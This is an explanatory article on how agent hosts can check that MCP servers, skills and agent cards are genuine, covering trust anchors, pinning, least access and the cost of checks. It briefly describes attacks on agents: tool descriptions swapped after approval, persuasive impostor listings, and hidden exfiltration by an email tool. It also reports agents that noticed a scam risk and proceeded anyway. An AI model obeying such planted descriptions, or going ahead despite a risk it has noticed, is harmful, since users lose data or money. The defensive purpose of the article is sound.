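The host should check a server again whenever its version, publisher, tool descriptions or requested access change, because the earlier approval was based on those details. The NSA warns that a server the user already trusts can often change what it does or what data it reads without a new approval. In one demonstration the NSA cites, a malicious server presented a harmless instruction at installation and replaced it after the second use. Comparing the tool descriptions before every use would have detected the change.

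If any check fails, the agent should refuse or ask the user. If it asks, it should describe the mismatch, for example that Acme's site lists the publisher as "acme" but this tool comes from "acme-mail-tools", because the user can't judge the tool from "Allow this tool?" alone.

| Step | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State which party the user means | Reference, by setting the target | Whether any item belongs to that party |
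| 2. Start from a trust anchor | Reference | Whether someone has taken over the anchor |
| 3. Check the expected identity | Origin | Whether a thief controls the account |
| 4. Pin what the user approved | Continuity | Whether the first approval was right |
| 5. Grant the least access | None, but it limits the harm from bad conduct | Misuse of the access granted |
| 6. Recheck on change | Continuity, and origin if the publisher changes | Whether the new version is safe |
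| 7. Refuse or ask | Reference, if the user clarifies what she meant | Whether her answer is right |

No step fully answers the conduct question. Scans and code reviews answer part of it, and limiting access reduces the damage when they miss something.

The traveller's agent can follow the same steps with the Hotel Bellevue. If she has stayed there before, the anchor can be the web address on her old booking confirmation. The agent downloads the agent card from that domain, stores its key, and at first sends only the dates and the number of guests. If the deposit request comes with a different key or an unexpected bank account, the agent stops and asks her.

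### What a clean scan is worth

The seven steps are a lot of work, and an example with illustrative figures shows the risk of skipping them for an item that a scanner has already passed. Suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 is an impostor, and the scanner catches 90% of impostors but also flags 5% of genuine items. Among 100,000 candidates, it flags 90 of the 100 impostors and 4,995 of the 99,900 genuine items, so about 1.8% of the 5,085 flagged items are impostors. Of the 94,915 items that pass, 10 are impostors, or about 0.01%.

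If an impostor could cost the user $50,000, an item that passes the scan still has an expected loss of $50,000 × 10/94,915, or about $5. A $1 check that establishes whether the item is genuine is therefore worth making even after a clean scan. A flagged item has an expected loss of about $885, but 98% of flagged items are genuine, so the agent should make the check rather than reject the item outright.

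The starting rate of impostors can matter more than the scan. Suppose an impostor is 20 times as likely as a genuine item to appear in open search results, because its publisher wrote the name and description to match such searches and bought fake downloads. The share of impostors among the results is then (20 × 0.001) / (20 × 0.001 + 0.999), or about 2%. The table uses illustrative figures to compare open search with the whole registry and an approved list, assuming the same scanner and possible loss.

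| Where the candidate came from | Impostors before the scan | Impostors among flagged items | Impostors among passed items | Expected loss on a passed item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | $0.05 |
| Whole registry | 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.01% | $5 |
| Open search | About 1 in 50 | 26% | 0.2% | $105 |

Running a $1 check on every install from the approved list would cost more than it saves, so the check should run when an item is added to the list.

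A 90% catch rate is also optimistic for impostors that contain no known malware, such as the credential-stealing skills that VirusTotal mostly missed. With a catch rate of 10%, an item picked from the whole registry that passed the scan would have an expected loss of about $47. If the user wants an official tool that doesn't exist, every item presented as that tool is an impostor, however good the scanner is.

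### Evidence an impostor can copy

A clean scan lowers the odds that an item is an impostor because impostors pass less often than genuine items do. Other evidence works the same way, so a feature that is equally common in impostors and genuine items doesn't help the agent tell them apart.

Popularity is weak evidence of authenticity because attackers can buy it, as they almost certainly did for the fake Privacy Filter. Low popularity is also weak evidence of impersonation, since most legitimate skills have few users.

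Polished text is easy to copy and can mislead an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. It recommends a standard format for descriptions that leaves out persuasive language. A host could rewrite listings in this format before the model reads them, which would remove any advantage an impostor gains from persuasive wording, although the impostor could still copy facts from the original listing.

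An old account may be stolen, or its owner may turn dishonest. The age of a release is more useful than the age of the account, but only if people inspect the release in the meantime. A one-day wait would have blocked most of the malicious npm releases in Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, but not the Paperclip clones.

A counterparty's own assurances are the weakest evidence that it is authentic. MCP servers can label their tools, for example as read-only. When developers proposed these labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a host could use a label it couldn't trust. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post by the project about the labels, acknowledges that a server can claim to be read-only and still delete the user's files. Hosts must treat the labels as untrusted unless they already trust the server.

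One exception is that an agent can usually believe a publisher who describes a listing as unofficial, because an impostor would have little reason to admit that.

### When a second source adds something

Two sources are independent if one mistake, or one stolen password, couldn't make both of them wrong. Suppose each of two directories wrongly accepts 1 impostor in 100. If they check separately and their errors are unrelated, both will accept 1 impostor in 10,000. If one copies the other, both will still accept 1 in 100, although the agent sees two listings that agree.

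Sources can share a weakness without copying each other. A registry's domain check and a page on the company's website both depend on control of the domain, so whoever takes over the domain can satisfy both. It is better to pair the website with an account number from a contract the user signed last year, because an attacker would have to alter both the website and a record in the user's own files.

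Another model may repeat the first one's mistake. In Yuan and colleagues' test, 15.3% of all recommendations of invented skills used names that at least two configurations had invented. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. Agents that read the same fake listing could easily all be wrong, so this would work better if they started from different evidence. For example, one could check the company's website and another the user's past invoices.

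### First contact

When there is no approved list, earlier contract or domain that the user knows, the agent can remember the first identity it sees, as some package software does with publishers. This is called trust on first use, and SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, commonly works this way.

Suppose an agent uses an email tool 50 times, and each choice from an open search has a 2% chance of being an impostor. If the agent chooses again for every use and the choices are independent, it has a 64% chance of using an impostor at least once (1 − 0.98^50). With trust on first use, the agent keeps its first choice, so that chance stays at 2%, but if the first choice is wrong, all 50 uses go to the impostor. The average number of bad uses is one under either method.

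Trust on first use helps much more when a single contact can do all the damage, as with a stolen password, than when the harm grows with every use, as it did with the emails that postmark-mcp forwarded. It also makes a careful first check more valuable, because that check protects all the later uses.

The agent can reduce the risk of a first contact by staking less on it. The traveller could choose a room that she pays for on arrival, or have her agent withhold her passport number until the hotel confirms the booking through a separate channel. The agent still shouldn't raise the limit automatically after several honest small transactions, because an impostor planning a large theft could complete a few small bookings properly first.

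### Model, host or person

The argument for letting the model decide is that only it can deal with the whole situation. It can work out that "my Acme mailbox" probably means Acme's own tool, read a fork's explanation of why it exists, and investigate a warning that a busy person would dismiss. But its judgement is unreliable when it has to act. In Wu and colleagues' scam test, many of the deceived agents had mentioned a risk and gone ahead anyway. The model also reads text that the impostor wrote, which can mislead it. A warning in the user's request helps but isn't enough.

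Host software is much better at enforcing a rule, because a program that compares two publisher identities gives the same answer however persuasive the listing is. The Model Context Protocol project advises developers to rely on "deterministic controls", meaning ordinary code that always applies the same rule, for safety guarantees and to use a server's labels only as hints.

Hosts would need some changes first. According to the project, most treat installation as the sign of trust and make no further distinctions. The NSA adds that many can't specify a unique identifier for a tool. The host must also fetch the expected identity directly from the trust anchor. If it takes that identity from a model that has read a fake website, it will compare the impostor's identity with itself, and the impostor will pass the check.

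The person knows what they meant and will bear the loss. They may also know things that no registry records, such as that their company changed email providers last month. But people are slow, and Dai, Sun and Tao found that they are bad at spotting deceptive tool descriptions.

The host should enforce the rule. The model can propose a party and gather evidence, and the person can settle an unclear request or approve an unusually risky action, but neither should be able to skip the identity check by accident. The six agencies similarly say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs a person's approval.

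### What is known about approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. Most of the evidence for it with agents is indirect. The Model Context Protocol project reports that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on isolating the software instead. Yuan and colleagues write that users tend to approve what their own agent recommends, but they cite another study for this and didn't measure it themselves. They also note that installation prompts often display only a skill's name, so even an attentive user may have nothing useful to read.

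A high approval rate wouldn't prove fatigue. If 1 request in 1,000 involved an impostor, a user who never made a mistake would approve 99.9% of requests. A proper test would plant fakes among ordinary requests and measure whether people caught a smaller share of the fakes as the number of requests grew.

Fatigue is likely for the same reason. At 40 requests a day, the user would meet one impostor every 25 working days and would learn from all the other requests that approving is safe. If the agent asked only about new publishers, changed identities and actions that are hard to undo, the user would see far fewer requests, and a larger share of them would deserve attention.

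Published rules differ on whether a person must approve each tool call. Model Context Protocol (2025), a copy of the November 2025 specification on a site outside the project's own, requires hosts to get explicit consent before any tool call. The July 2026 version on the same site, Model Context Protocol (2026), recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, which a host could allow with a stop button and no prompt. The agencies' guidance reserves prior approval for high-impact actions, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that advice in July. The agencies' approach seems better for frequent, low-risk calls if the host has already checked who made the tool.

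### Guidance for hosts and agents

The agencies' guidance on impersonation describes "squatting" as publishing malicious tools or agents under legitimate or similar names, and recommends an approved list of tools and versions that the organisation regularly verifies. When an agent is uncertain, it should by default stop and refer the matter to a person. For communication between agents, the agencies recommend keeping a trusted registry and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in it. That suits a company with its own agents, but it would stop the traveller's agent from dealing with any unfamiliar hotel.

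*A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025), from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends secure ways of finding servers, minimal access and human oversight. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) included supply-chain weaknesses in its list of ten main risks for agents. OWASP's separate list for MCP has a matching entry. Microsoft's guidance on that entry, *Software Supply Chain Attacks & Dependency Tampering*, recommends installing from private collections of vetted packages, verifying signatures, provenance or hashes for critical items, and having people review sensitive updates.

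These documents agree on limiting access and controlling changes, which correspond to the later steps of the procedure. They give less guidance on the earlier steps. For example, the agencies tell organisations to verify that components come from trusted sources, but say little about how to find the right source when several publishers use similar names.

The NSA advises choosing actively supported projects, which is sensible because the maintainers of many popular MCP servers have abandoned them. But this advice can lead a user to a malicious copy that an attacker presents as the maintained version, much as the TrojanPony attacker advertised "improved" skills. The user should look for a successor on the original project's own page and give little weight to a fork's claim to be one.

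### A tested way to limit access

In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system that enforces the fifth step. It is modelled on Android, where an app has to declare the permissions it needs. Each MCP server gets a list of the files, network addresses and secrets it may use, and a separate program blocks everything else. The server's code doesn't have to change.

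The researchers collected the 296 most popular MCP servers and showed that a program could write such lists from a server's source code. They sent 96 of the lists to the servers' developers, and those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes. In tests with several malicious servers, the system blocked most of the attacks and added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds. In one attack the researchers describe, a maps server secretly contacts a different address. A list that allowed only the genuine maps service would stop it.

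Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't prevent a server from misusing a permission it legitimately has. Postmark-mcp would have been a hard case, because an email tool needs permission to send email, and adding a hidden recipient requires no other permission. Writing the permission list from the server's own code is also risky, because a list based on an impostor's code may include everything the impostor wants. Somebody should therefore compare the list with what the user's task requires.

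No single defence covers all of these problems. Acharya and Gupta compared 12 existing defences with their list of threats to MCP systems and found that none addressed more than 34% of the threats. They didn't measure how well each defence works, but their finding still supports combining limited access with identity checks, since one can stop an impostor that gets past the other.

Protections that users have to switch on may reach only a minority of users. According to the Model Context Protocol project, about 17% of users enable the read-only mode of GitHub's server. A host that started new tools in such a mode would protect the rest as well, but it would add a request whenever a tool needed to change something.

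### Newcomers, delays and wrongly blocked tools

The main objection to approved lists is that they favour whoever is already on them. A list may accept only developers who already have users, which a new developer can't get until they're listed. Lists can also make agents less useful, as in the skill tests where retrieval made two of the four models worse at finding the right skill.

A publisher doesn't have to be well known to pass an authenticity check. A volunteer's tool called "alice/mail-for-acme" passes if it really comes from Alice and the user wanted any tool that works with Acme. The host can run it on a test mailbox first, and grant access to real mail after someone has reviewed the code. Newcomers are still at a disadvantage, but a smaller one than if an approved list excluded them.

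Checks also slow useful work, and some will block genuine items. Suppose, again for illustration, that the $1 check wrongly blocks 1% of genuine items and each mistake wastes $50 of time. The average cost of the check rises to about $1.50, still well below the $5 expected loss on a passed item from the whole registry. If the check wrongly blocked 10%, it would cost about $6 and no longer be worth making for items from the whole registry, but it would still be worth making for items from an open search.

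Limiting access can replace some of this checking. If the tool could cause at most $500 of damage instead of $50,000, the expected loss on a passed item from the whole registry would fall from about $5 to 5 cents, and even the $1 check would cost too much. A host can reasonably run a weather tool with no access to files, passwords or private messages after a quick automatic check, but it should require all seven steps for a tool that reads the user's mail.
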